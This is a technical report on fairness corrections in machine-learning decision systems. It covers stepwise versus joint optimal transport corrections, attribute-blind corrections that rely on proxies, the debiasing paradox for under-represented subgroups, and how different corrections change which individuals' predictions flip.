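Hu and colleagues state that the order of the steps does not affect the final scores, and that the result is the same as treating all combinations of the attributes as a single attribute. The claim matters because it would spare an institution from estimating score distributions for very small subgroups, as Hu and colleagues note in a summary of the paper. EquiPy's documentation repeats the claim.

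The claim holds in the additive example but not in general. The calculation below is original to this report. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a correction or reply to the paper.

In the interaction example, men score higher than women in the majority and lower in the minority. The race step moves the majority down and the minority up by 0.05. Men and women then each have one subgroup centered on 0.55 and one on 0.45, so, as with thresholds, no sex gap remains and the procedure stops. A joint correction treats the four subgroups as values of a single attribute and gives each a mean of 0.50.

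| Subgroup | Original mean | Race, then sex | Sex, then race | Joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.500 |
| Majority women | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.457 | 0.500 |
| Minority men | 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.457 | 0.500 |
| Minority women | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.500 |

Starting with sex leads to slightly different scores. Men and women both average 0.50 initially, but men's scores range from 0.15 to 0.85 and women's from 0.25 to 0.75. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* warns that equal averages can hide unequal distributions like these. The sex step narrows the spread of men's scores and widens that of women's. The race step then closes the race gap but makes the distributions for men and women differ again, with about 7% of men and 13% of women below 0.30 and the same shares above 0.70.

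The joint correction does not change majority women's scores, while the stepwise correction lowers them by 0.05 (or 0.043) and raises minority women's scores by the same amount.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof in the paper's supplement averages the distributions of majority men and minority men, does the same for women, and then averages the two results. This gives the same answer whichever attribute goes first, so the argument is sound. But the formula for a single step, in both the paper and EquiPy, uses the distribution of the whole majority, with men and women pooled.

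The proof applies to averaged distributions, but the software pools scores, which gives a different result. In the interaction example, pooling men's scores produces a distribution that runs from 0.15 to 0.85. Averaging the two subgroups rank by rank produces one that runs from 0.25 to 0.75, no wider than either subgroup's own distribution.

There is a related gap in an earlier step of the supplement, where Hu and colleagues argue that the joint correction has the smallest error of all corrections with zero unfairness. They define unfairness as the sum of the race and sex figures, and both figures are zero after the race step in the interaction example. That step has an average squared shift of 0.0025, half the joint correction's 0.005. So the joint correction has the smallest error among corrections that give all four subgroups the same distribution, which is a stricter requirement than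 zero unfairness as the paper defines it.

The slides from 2024 call the aim of treating attributes jointly "intersectional fairness" and the aim of treating them one at a time "sequential fairness". The two aims are separate in this calculation, because achieving sequential fairness does not also achieve intersectional fairness.

### When race and sex are correlated

Order can matter much more when the attributes are correlated. Suppose the majority has 750 men and 250 women, and the minority has 250 men and 750 women. Scores depend only on sex, with men's spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.70 and women's from 0.30 to 0.50. The majority still averages 0.55 and the minority 0.45, because the majority has more men.

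If the correction adjusts for sex first, it lowers men's scores by 0.10 and raises women's by 0.10. Each of the four subgroups then averages 0.50, so the race gap disappears along with the sex gap.

If it takes race first, the result is very different:

| | Original mean | After race step | After sex step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 0.600 | 0.544 | 0.478 |
| Majority women | 0.400 | 0.367 | 0.433 |
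| Minority men | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.567 |
| Minority women | 0.400 | 0.456 | 0.522 |
| Whole majority | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| Whole minority | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.533 |

The race step closes the race gap. The sex step then raises women's scores and lowers men's by 0.067. Because most of the minority are women, this opens a new race gap in the opposite direction, two-thirds the size of the old one. Race had no effect on the original scores once sex was known, but after both steps minority men score 0.089 higher than majority men.

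The increases in the two case studies fit this pattern, but they are far smaller and may have another cause. The software estimates each map on one set of records and applies it to another, so some unfairness always remains, and the amount could change between steps.

Hu and colleagues tested their claim, and both orders ended at the same point in their charts. One test used 10,000 artificial records with three sensitive attributes, where the outcome was a plain sum of the attributes, the other variables and noise. A plain sum has no interaction, so order makes no difference if the attributes are independent. The census data did have an interaction, but the charts compare total error and total unfairness, which can match or nearly match even when individual scores differ. In the interaction example, the two stepwise results have almost the same totals, and neither total shows that majority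 women are 0.10 below minority women.

So the claim may be close to true for whole groups in data like the census sample, where race and sex are probably not strongly correlated. But it is a poor basis for assuming that subgroups end up equal.

The proof suggests a remedy. If the race step ran separately among men and among women, and the sex step then compared the results, the order would no longer matter and the outcome would match the joint correction. This requires estimating the distribution of every subgroup, which the stepwise method was meant to avoid. It is feasible with two attributes and a sample of this size, because the 16% of census records that Hu and colleagues set aside for estimation would include roughly 4,900 minority women.

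## Corrections that do not see a sensitive attribute

Group thresholds and optimal transport use a person's group to adjust their score. Many institutions cannot do this, because the law forbids them to use race or sex in individual decisions or because nobody recorded the attribute.

An attribute-blind correction uses the attribute only in training. For example, a developer can add a penalty for the gap between men and women to the training objective but leave sex out of the model's inputs, so the model scores everyone by the same formula. If the training data also lacks the attribute, the developer can correct only for the attributes it includes. Those corrections still change predictions for people who differ on the missing attribute.

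### How a blind correction closes a gap

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) make three criticisms of blind corrections in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*

A blind correction, which does not take the sensitive attribute as an input, can still use it indirectly through other features. If a formula g(x) gives a person's sex from the other features x, then any rule f(x, sex) is the same as f(x, g(x)), which has no input for sex. A flexible enough blind correction can then apply separate thresholds to men and women. Features rarely determine sex completely, but blind corrections give developers a reason to add features that predict sex, even if those features don't help predict the outcome.

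Usually the features only partly predict the sensitive attribute. The correction then raises scores for people whose features resemble those of the disadvantaged group, including some people outside the group, and lowers scores for people whose features don't, including some of the group's members. For example, a correction meant to help women can cause an employer to reject a woman whose features are more typical of men.

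Blind corrections also reduce accuracy. Group thresholds make the fewest mistakes for any given selection rates, so a blind correction that selects the same shares of women and men, but not the same people, makes more mistakes.

### Hair length and graduate admissions

To illustrate the problem, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. Past employers had looked only at work experience, and an applicant with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. Men averaged 11 years and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which employers had ignored.

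A correction that did not use gender brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's, partly by favoring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were no longer hired because their hair was short, and several long-haired men were hired who would not have been on experience alone.

The researchers then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers added artificial discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other features revealed little about gender. Given a random woman and a random man, a model trained to predict gender from those features could tell which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

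Even so, the blind correction relied on these weak signals. Of the 43 students in the test data who lost their place, five were women whose other features resembled those of men. Many who gained a place were men whose features resembled those of women. Five cases are too few to estimate how often women lose places this way, but they show that it can happen without an obvious proxy like hair length.

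Without a correction, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The blind correction raised this to 77.6%, the most it could achieve. Group thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and close to 100% with an accuracy loss of less than 1%.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the disadvantaged group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, with group thresholds set to match the blind correction's accuracy.

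| Dataset | No correction | Blind correction | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The blind correction slightly widened the gap in two of the five. The cause may be this particular method, which penalizes an approximation of the gap rather than the gap itself.

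### The best blind rule still guesses

A better algorithm would not remove the reliance on proxies. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, worked out what the most accurate blind predictor looks like under demographic parity with two groups. It depends on only two numbers for each person: the uncorrected prediction and a quantity proportional to

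Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x)/p₁ − P(group 2 | x)/p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. Δ is positive if a person's features make them more likely than the average person to belong to group 1. As Lipton and colleagues had conjectured, the best blind predictor therefore treats people according to an estimate of the attribute it does not receive.

Two women with the same uncorrected prediction can have different values of Δ and so get different corrected predictions. In general, the best blind predictor does not preserve the order of people's predictions within their group, whereas the optimal transport correction that uses the attribute does. Divol and Gaucher also show that the best blind yes-or-no rules can be inconsistent with one another, because a candidate rejected when the bar is low may be accepted when it is raised and fewer people get in.

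Yang and colleagues extend the result for yes-or-no decisions to several attributes. The threshold is again a sum with a part for race and a part for sex, but each part now depends on the probability that the person belongs to each group. If there are as many men as women, the sex part under demographic parity works out as

c × (1 − 2w)

where w is the estimated probability that the person is a woman and c is the same number for everyone. Suppose women have the lower selection rate, so that c is positive. A woman with w = 0.9 gets a lower threshold, but a woman with w = 0.4 gets a higher one, as if she were a man.

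### When a proxy fits one subgroup better

The women with a low w may come mostly from one subgroup. In an illustrative example, half of all applicants are women, a fifth of the women belong to a minority, and a single trait is the only clue to a person's sex. The blind correction adds b to the scores of people with the trait and subtracts b from everyone else's.

| | Share with the trait | Average shift |
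|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | −0.6b |
| Majority women | 90% | +0.8b |
| Minority women | 40% | −0.2b |
| All women | 80% | +0.6b |

Under the formula above, predictions shift by b for people with the trait and by −b for people without it, because a person with the trait is a woman with probability 80% and a person without it is a woman with probability 20%. If a share h of a subgroup has the trait, the subgroup's average shift is hb − (1 − h)b = (2h − 1)b, which is negative when h is below one half.

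If men's scores are 0.12 higher than women's on average, b = 0.10 closes the gap. Women gain 0.06 on average, but minority women lose 0.02 on average, because 40% of them gain 0.10 and the other 60% lose 0.10. A correction that used sex directly would have raised every woman's score by 0.06. An auditor who compared only the average scores of men and women would find no difference between the two corrections.

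The loss arises because the correction treats the trait the same way for everyone. A correction that can use race but not sex can account for the trait's absence being weak evidence about sex among minority applicants. If a fifth of the men also belong to the minority, minority women then gain on average, though only about a tenth as much as majority women. A logistic regression like those in the admissions experiment would need an extra term for the combination of race and trait to make this adjustment.

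*Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) shows that a blind correction's reordering of people within a group can make sense, but only if the original scores were biased within that group, for instance because past employers had penalized the trait itself.

### Why institutions use blind corrections anyway

The main argument for blind corrections is that some laws restrict the use of race or sex in decisions about individuals, and leaving these attributes out of a model's inputs is one way to comply. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* explains, for example, that EU law limits hiring quotas. Blind corrections are also practical for an institution that has the attribute in its research data but doesn't ask applicants for it.

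Lipton and colleagues reply that a model reconstructing sex from other features should be "no less legally suspect" than one that uses sex openly. They point out that US employment law also covers intentional discrimination through proxies.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, draw on political philosophy to argue that ignoring race does not necessarily make an unjust society more just, even though a just society might have no need to consider race. This is a fair objection to blindness as a principle, but it is little help to an employer that must obey current law and needs to know whether newer blind methods do less harm.

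### What newer methods change

Recent methods have made blind corrections more accurate. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) presents one, FAUST, which builds on Divol and Gaucher's result. FAUST matches people whose features suggest one group with people whose features suggest the other, and moves their predictions closer together. Anyone with Δ = 0 keeps the original prediction.

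The researchers tested FAUST on the grades of 20,649 law students and on crime rates in 1,994 US communities. In both tests it came close to the accuracy of corrections that use the true attribute. A simpler approach is to guess each person's group and apply the usual correction for that group. This generally fails to reach parity because people whose group is guessed wrongly get the other group's adjustment.

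FAUST also offers two kinds of partial correction. One partly corrects everyone's predictions. The other brings some people's predictions fully together and leaves the rest unchanged, so the people whose predictions are hardest to change may get no correction.

Progress on subgroups is limited. FAUST handles only two groups, and Generali Lince and colleagues call extending it to more groups an open challenge. Yang and colleagues' method can treat every combination of race and sex as a separate group, but it has to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each one. In their experiments, not seeing the sensitive attributes worsened results more on COMPAS, a set of criminal risk records, than on the larger Adult dataset, probably because there was less data for these estimates. Small subgroups are likely to have the same problem.

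Another approach is to weaken the proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes how to find and adjust single features that are strongly related to a demographic group, even a rare one. The method would probably flag the trait in the example above, but it does not deal with sets of features that reveal the attribute only in combination.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) uses no demographic data. Its algorithm learns how to divide people into groups and trains a separate classifier for each. The paper proves that this can work as well as dividing people by the true attribute if the learned groups can match the real ones. Nothing ensures that they will match a small subgroup such as minority women.

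"Without harm" usually refers to whole groups. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a correction passes if no group's error is higher than under the original model. A correction could meet this standard for women as a whole and still make more mistakes about minority women than the original model did.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that looks directly for reliance on proxies. The test calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's prediction, then trains a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently, even if their selection rates are equal. The hair-length model would probably fail this test, since the points it gives for hair are a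 good predictor of sex.

Newer methods lose less accuracy from working without the sensitive attribute, but there is little evidence that they protect members of a group who don't resemble the rest of it. Even the best rule that works without the attribute relies on a guess about it, and a more accurate method only comes closer to that rule.

### The debiasing paradox

When one attribute is missing from the data, a correction based on another can harm a subgroup already badly off. Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2021), in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups*, call this the debiasing paradox. They consider quotas that give each group a share of places equal to its share of the candidates.

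Caregiving is an everyday example. Part of the pay gap between women and men comes from a wage penalty for mothers. If an employer corrects for sex but has no record of who cares for children, the correction also favors women without children over men who look after theirs.

The paradox has a weak form, in which some under-represented subgroup loses, and a strong form, in which the most under-represented subgroup loses. Smirnov and colleagues cite an earlier study of elections that found the weak form. Minority quotas could increase the number of minority women elected but reduce the number of majority women, who were already under-represented. The race correction in the first four-subgroup example had the same effect on majority women although race and sex were independent, so the weak form does not require correlated attributes.

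The strong form does require correlation in their model, which they describe with colors and shapes. In terms of caregiving, suppose that ability has the same distribution in every subgroup, but that employers subtract c from the perceived ability of caregivers and add a to that of women. A share f of men and 1 − f of women are caregivers, with f below one half. The average bias is then

men: −cf

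women: a − c(1 − f)

Men appear to have the advantage if −cf is greater than a − c(1 − f), which simplifies to

c(1 − 2f) > a

The left side is the caregiving penalty times the difference between the shares of women and men who are caregivers. If the inequality holds, a quota helps women and hurts men, including caregiving men, who have the lowest perceived ability. If employers have no preference between women and men (a = 0), any caregiving penalty satisfies the inequality. The derivation comes from the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020).

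Their main example uses f = 0.2, c = 1.5 and a = 0.5, in standard deviations of ability. If an employer selects the top 20% of candidates, these values give the following selection rates:

| Subgroup | Bias | No quota | Quota for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not caregivers | +0.5 | 50% | 59% |
| Men, not caregivers | 0 | 31% | 25% |
| Women, caregivers | −1.0 | 7% | 10% |
| Men, caregivers | −1.5 | 2.2% | 1.4% |

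The quota changes the rates for women and men from 15% and 25% to 20% each. It also helps the subgroup that was best off and removes more than a third of the worst-off subgroup's places.

The inequality compares averages, so it can be wrong when selection is very strict. With the same values, women who are not caregivers have the highest perceived ability. Women therefore already hold more than half of the top 0.1% of places, and a quota would help men.

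Smirnov and colleagues also measure how quotas affect the true ability of the people selected. In their simulations, quotas raise average ability when the two attributes are uncorrelated but can lower it when they are correlated, for example when employers strongly penalize caregiving but not sex. In the example above, the quota raises the average slightly, from 1.18 to 1.20 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.40 for an unbiased selection. So a quota can improve selection overall and still harm the worst-off subgroup.

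### How strong the evidence from real data is

The 2020 version analyzes four real datasets. Among 5,779 employees of the City of Chicago, a quota for women in the best-paid positions would reduce the share of part-time men, who were already under-represented. Among 80,210 scientists ranked by citations, a quota for women would likewise reduce the share of men outside the United States. In the COMPAS data, correcting risk scores for sex would leave fewer non-Black men among the highest scores, which would benefit them because a high score means a high predicted risk.

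Only the fourth dataset, of 2,751 Russian students, appears to show the strong form. The researchers report that a quota for students from smaller cities would harm the poorer students from those cities, who are the most under-represented subgroup. This result cannot be right as described, because a quota that lowers the cutoff for students from smaller cities also lowers it for the poorer ones. The 2021 version leaves out all four datasets, so the argument for the strong form depends on the model.

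The Chicago calculation also depends on a proxy, because the researchers inferred sex from first names. They warn that this is less reliable for people from non-Western backgrounds. A correction based on such guesses could fail minority women as the trait in the earlier example did.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

An institution can try to estimate the missing attribute. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this as a common approach when legal or privacy restrictions rule out demographic data. The institution can then use the estimates to measure or correct a gap between groups.

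Estimated attributes tend to make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose the true approval rates of majority and minority applicants differ by 10 percentage points, 20% of the people labeled as minority are really majority, and 5% of those labeled as majority are really minority. If mislabeled people are approved at the same rates as the rest of their true groups, the measured difference is 10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5 points. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that estimated race shrinks gaps in this way even when most of the labels are correct.

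An institution can check whether a quota has reduced the share of caregiving men among the people it selects by estimating that share, without labeling individuals. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris, 2025) presents a method for estimating such shares in search rankings, which outperformed existing methods across several sensitive attributes. The method can handle attributes with more than two values, so it could in principle treat the four combinations of sex and caregiving as a single attribute, provided that both are known for some records.

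## Experiments that track which people's predictions change

An institution that has chosen demographic parity still has to pick a correction, and standard software packages offer many. Developers usually compare corrections by accuracy and by the gap they leave between groups, but two corrections can match on both and still change decisions for different people. Suppose a bank approves 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. It can reach parity by rejecting 20 of the approved men or by approving 20 more women, and it can choose those 20 people in many ways.

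### Five corrections and the people they change

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured how much the choice matters. They trained a neural network for accuracy alone on each of five public datasets, then compared it with five corrections for demographic parity:

- fair representations, which rewrites the training data to remove information about the group and trains a new model on the result;
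- adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess a person's group from the prediction and the main network learns to make that harder;
- exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of models under a fairness constraint and draws one at random for each decision;
- reject option, which changes the predictions that the original model is least sure of;
- group thresholds.

Each dataset had one sensitive attribute with two values: sex in three of them, race in COMPAS and age in a set of bank records. For each correction, the researchers listed everyone whose prediction differed from the original model's. The overlap is then

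(people on every list) / (people on at least one list)

If two corrections each change the predictions for 100 people, and 50 people are in both groups, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. Krco and colleagues found overlaps below 9% on every dataset, and below 2% for the demographic parity corrections on a set of credit records.

The overlap measure is strict, because a single unusual correction can bring it close to zero. A correction that changes very few people's predictions also limits how high the overlap can be. On the credit records, reject option changed predictions for 0.42% of people and exponentiated gradient for 18.4%, so the overlap could not have been much above 2% even if the larger group had included everyone in the smaller one. On Adult, the corrections changed predictions for 8.6% to 18.9% of people, so the overlap could have reached about 45%. The low overlap there therefore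 reflects real differences in whose predictions the corrections change.

The corrections also differed more than the comparison suggests. On Adult, exponentiated gradient classified 77% of people correctly, while fair representations, adversarial training and reject option classified 82% or 83% correctly. Only 24% of people in the dataset have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time. Few developers would consider exponentiated gradient equal to the other three on this dataset.

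### Ten runs of the same correction

Krco and colleagues also ran each correction ten times. The table compares the share of people whose prediction changed in an average run with the share whose prediction changed in all ten.

| Correction | Adult, average run | Adult, every run | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
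| Adversarial training | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| Fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 18.9% | 0.06% | 31.1% | 29.7% |

Reject option and group thresholds apply a fixed rule to a finished model, so they change nearly the same people's predictions in each run. Group thresholds are less stable under equalized odds, which can require random decisions. On Adult, they changed predictions for 4.6% of people in an average run, but only 1.6% of people had their predictions changed in every run. The corrections that train a new model mostly change different people's predictions each time. Exponentiated gradient was the least stable on Adult but very stable on COMPAS, perhaps because one model had most of the probability in the random draw there.

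The "every run" standard is strict, since it excludes a person whose prediction changed in nine runs out of ten. Retraining an ordinary neural network also changes some predictions, and the table has no baseline for that, so it is unclear how much of the instability comes from the corrections. The cause may not matter to an applicant. An institution normally trains a model once, so it never sees the results of the other nine runs.

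In *Stochastic Fairness Interventions Are Arbitrary*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2025) studied randomized corrections from standard toolkits and found that members of different groups can face different risks of an arbitrary decision.

### Five questions about a correction

To make these differences visible, Krco and colleagues propose a checklist called FRAME. It needs only some test records and the predictions of the original and corrected models, and asks five questions:

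1. How many people's predictions changed?
2. How many of them gained, and how many lost?
3. What are the resulting selection rates?
4. What kinds of people did the changes affect?
5. Do some subgroups still have a large gap?

Corrections that adjust a finished model generally changed the fewest predictions. On COMPAS, for example, exponentiated gradient changed about twice as many predictions as group thresholds.

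On the Adult dataset, every demographic parity correction except exponentiated gradient closed the gap mainly by changing men's predictions from high to low income. Some changes worked against parity by raising a man's prediction or lowering a woman's. These made up more than 37% of the changes with exponentiated gradient and more than 15% with fair representations.

The resulting selection rates on Adult differ widely, although the three corrections have similar accuracy and all come close to parity:

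| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial training | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Reject option | 9.3% | 8.8% |

With the reject option method, men lost two-thirds of their high-income predictions and women gained none, which is an example of levelling down. The fair representations method doubled women's selection rate.

For the fourth question, the researchers compared women whose predictions changed only under fair representations with women whose predictions changed only under adversarial training. Marital status, relationship status and education best distinguished the two sets. Given one woman from each set, a simple linear model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time. For men, the researchers compared fair representations with reject option. Country of origin and capital gains separated those two sets.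 Fair representations tended to change predictions for men from outside the United States, so the choice between these two corrections for sex also affected predictions for foreign-born men.

When the researchers retrained the corrections, however, different features separated the sets. The changes can fall mostly on one subgroup, but which subgroup may depend on the run, so these results don't show that fair representations always affect foreign-born men.

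For the fifth question, the researchers split Adult into ten age bands and, in each band, divided the lower of the two sexes' selection rates by the higher. After correction, this ratio was above 90% over the whole dataset but consistently below 50% for people under 26, though reject option did slightly better than the other corrections. Krco and colleagues suspect that the corrections fail there because sex and income are most unevenly distributed in those age bands. A ratio can exaggerate the problem when few people have high incomes. For example, rates of 1% and 2.5% give a ratio of 40% but differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

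### How much corrections reorder a group

Counting changed decisions mixes two effects, because a correction can select more or fewer people and can also put them in a different order. Goethals and colleagues separated the two. They applied seven corrections with default settings to five datasets and compared each new ranking with the original one, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs)

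A value of 1 means that nobody changed places, 0 means that the new order is unrelated to the old one, and −1 means that it is the exact reverse. If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. These are the results for Adult, where the actual share of people with high incomes is 23.9%:

| Correction | τ, everyone | τ, women | τ, men | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24.7% |
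| Fair representations | 0.318 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.5% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.770 | 0.726 | 0.761 | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training | 0.729 | 0.780 | 0.812 | 16.1% |
| Meta fair classifier | 0.638 | 0.640 | 0.663 | 17.8% |
| Reject option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 39.3% |
| Equalized odds flips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.1% |
| Group thresholds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16.7% |

The disparate impact remover adjusts each feature to make its distribution similar across groups, and the meta fair classifier builds a chosen fairness measure into training. Adversarial training reversed the order of about 11% of all pairs of women. Some of this could again come from retraining, but retraining alone does not necessarily reorder many people. The remover also trains a new model, yet its τ on Dutch census data was 0.992.

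Fair representations left the order within each sex essentially random, yet the τ for everyone was 0.318. Because women made up about a third of the dataset, a τ that high means roughly five in six pairs of a woman and a man kept their order. The new ranking was therefore little more than a ranking by sex, which is close to the opposite of what the correction is for. It still met demographic parity because it selected almost nobody, or, on the Dutch data, because it selected everyone.

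One result looks like a technical error. On law school data, the meta fair classifier had a τ of −0.758, which Goethals and colleagues take as a sign of how random the effects can be. But the classifier ranked a student who passed the bar above one who failed only 12.2% of the time. Reversed, the ranking would have been right 87.8% of the time, almost as often as the original model (88.2%). Swapped "pass" and "fail" labels would explain this better than randomness would.

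Goethals and colleagues object to comparing corrections whose selection rates range from 0.5% to 39.3%, because an employer or college usually has a fixed number of places. They recommend first comparing how well each correction ranks people within each group, then setting thresholds to fit the number of places and the chosen fairness criterion.

Even a correction's name is little help in predicting who gains. In this experiment, reject option raised women's selection rate on Adult from roughly 7% to 36% and men's from 33% to 41%. On the same dataset, Krco and colleagues' version left women's rate unchanged and cut men's to 9%. Details of the code can also determine which group benefits. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness Theatre* that two of six corrections favored groups that were already better off, because the code used group size to identify the disadvantaged group.

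### When reordering a group can be justified

Let *p* be a person's probability of the good outcome without any bias, and let S be a score learned from biased records. The best decision rules according to *p* select everyone with *p* above some threshold. Goethals and colleagues prove that separate thresholds on S for each group can reproduce all of these rules if and only if S and *p* rank the members of each group in the same order.

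In one example, education predicts income equally well for women and men, but bias lowers every woman's score by 10%. A woman then needs an unbiased probability of about 0.56 to reach a common threshold of 0.50. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.45 removes the bias completely without changing how women rank, so a correction that reranks them could only do worse.

The answer is different if the bias varies among women. Suppose it lowers majority women's scores by 10% and minority women's by 20%:

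| | Fair probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A majority woman | 0.55 | 0.495 |
| A minority woman | 0.60 | 0.480 |

If the lender should approve people whose fair probability is above 0.58, it should approve the minority woman and refuse the majority woman. A single threshold for women cannot do both, so the lender has to rerank women, for example by setting thresholds of 0.522 for majority women and 0.464 for minority women.

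Bias against a subgroup is therefore a reason to rerank people within a larger group, and a τ of 1 does not prove that a correction treats subgroups well. But the theorem does not justify any particular reranking. Fair probabilities cannot be observed, and if the recorded outcomes are biased, a reranking that moves people in the right direction can look like a loss of accuracy. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* that even a calibrated classifier can treat qualified members of a group unfairly unless it meets a condition on the order of people within the group.

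### What happens to a subgroup near the threshold

Corrections differ in whose predictions they change. Group thresholds and reject option classification change predictions for people whose scores are nearest the cut-off. The equalized odds method that Goethals and colleagues tested flips decisions at random within a group, regardless of score. Fair representations and adversarial training produce a new model, so whose predictions change depends on what that model learned.

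These rules have different effects on a subgroup with many scores near the threshold. In an invented example, a lender with a threshold of 0.50 has refused 400 majority women and 200 minority women. The majority women's scores are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.50, and the minority women's scores are spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.50. The lender wants to approve 90 more women.

| How the lender picks 90 women | Majority women | Minority women |
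|---|---|---|
| Nearest the threshold | 30 (7.5% of those refused) | 60 (30%) |
| At random | 60 (15%) | 30 (15%) |

Each 0.01 reduction in the women's threshold approves 10 more majority women and 20 more minority women, so lowering it to 0.47 gives minority women two-thirds of the new approvals. Random selection halves the number of newly approved minority women. It also approves some majority women with scores near 0.10 while refusing minority women with scores of 0.49.

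The advantage becomes a loss when a threshold rises. If minority men's scores were clustered just above 0.50 and the lender raised the men's threshold from 0.50 to 0.53, minority men would lose a larger share of their approvals than other men.

A relearned model can raise some people's scores and lower others'. Suppose it moves each score up or down by 0.03 with equal probability, and that women's scores are as dense just above the 0.50 threshold as just below it. About 30 minority women then gain approval and 30 lose it, compared with 15 and 15 for majority women. Neither group's selection rate changes, but twice as many minority women as majority women get a different decision. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) state the general rule that if no score moves by more than δ, only people within δ of the threshold can get a different decision.

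Krco and colleagues found in an exploratory check that most corrections mainly changed predictions for people near the threshold. Before applying a correction, a developer can therefore count how many people in each subgroup score just above and just below the threshold to get a rough warning of whose predictions may change. The count is less useful for random flips, or for a correction like fair representations on the Adult dataset, which changed scores substantially.

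### Later work on arbitrary changes

Later work has both supported and qualified the claim that fairness corrections make individual decisions more arbitrary. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, showed that corrections aimed only at accuracy and group fairness can increase disagreement between similar models about the same person. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports this finding, along with the reply that fairness need not increase disagreement, because averaging many models often reduces it while maintaining group fairness.

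Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement than Krco and colleagues did. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, they used records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates. Two systems picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%. The remaining people mostly had scores near the threshold.

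The 91% counts everyone, while the overlap of under 9% counts only people whose prediction changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Two corrections that each change 10% of people, with half of those people in common, agree about 90% of people but have an overlap of only 33%. The 78 systems also came from one method with tight limits on how it could weigh each feature, which Singh and Castillo suggest may have helped the systems agree. Their result is reassuring for an institution that restricts its models in this way, but it doesn't show that different kinds of correction would agree.

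Newer evidence on the direction of prediction changes is more favorable to corrections than the Adult results. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight corrections on tabular data and found that all of them tended to raise the disadvantaged group's selection rate and lower the other group's. The disadvantaged group's rate rose by a large amount in 38% to 84% of tasks, depending on the correction.

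Researchers have also begun trying to minimize the number of changed predictions. In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for departing from the original model. In one example on COMPAS, their correction changed 8% of predictions and raised the ratio between the two groups' selection rates from 0.60 to 0.78, while accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. It generally needed fewer changes than competing corrections with similar accuracy and fairness.

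A correction that changes few predictions can still concentrate those changes in one group. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changes, demographic parity improves most when a correction only raises one group's selection rate or only lowers the other's. On the Adult dataset, raising women to men's original selection rate would change about 6% of predictions. Lowering men to women's rate would change about twice as many, because there are twice as many men. When the advantaged group is the smaller one, taking selections away from its members requires the fewest changes.

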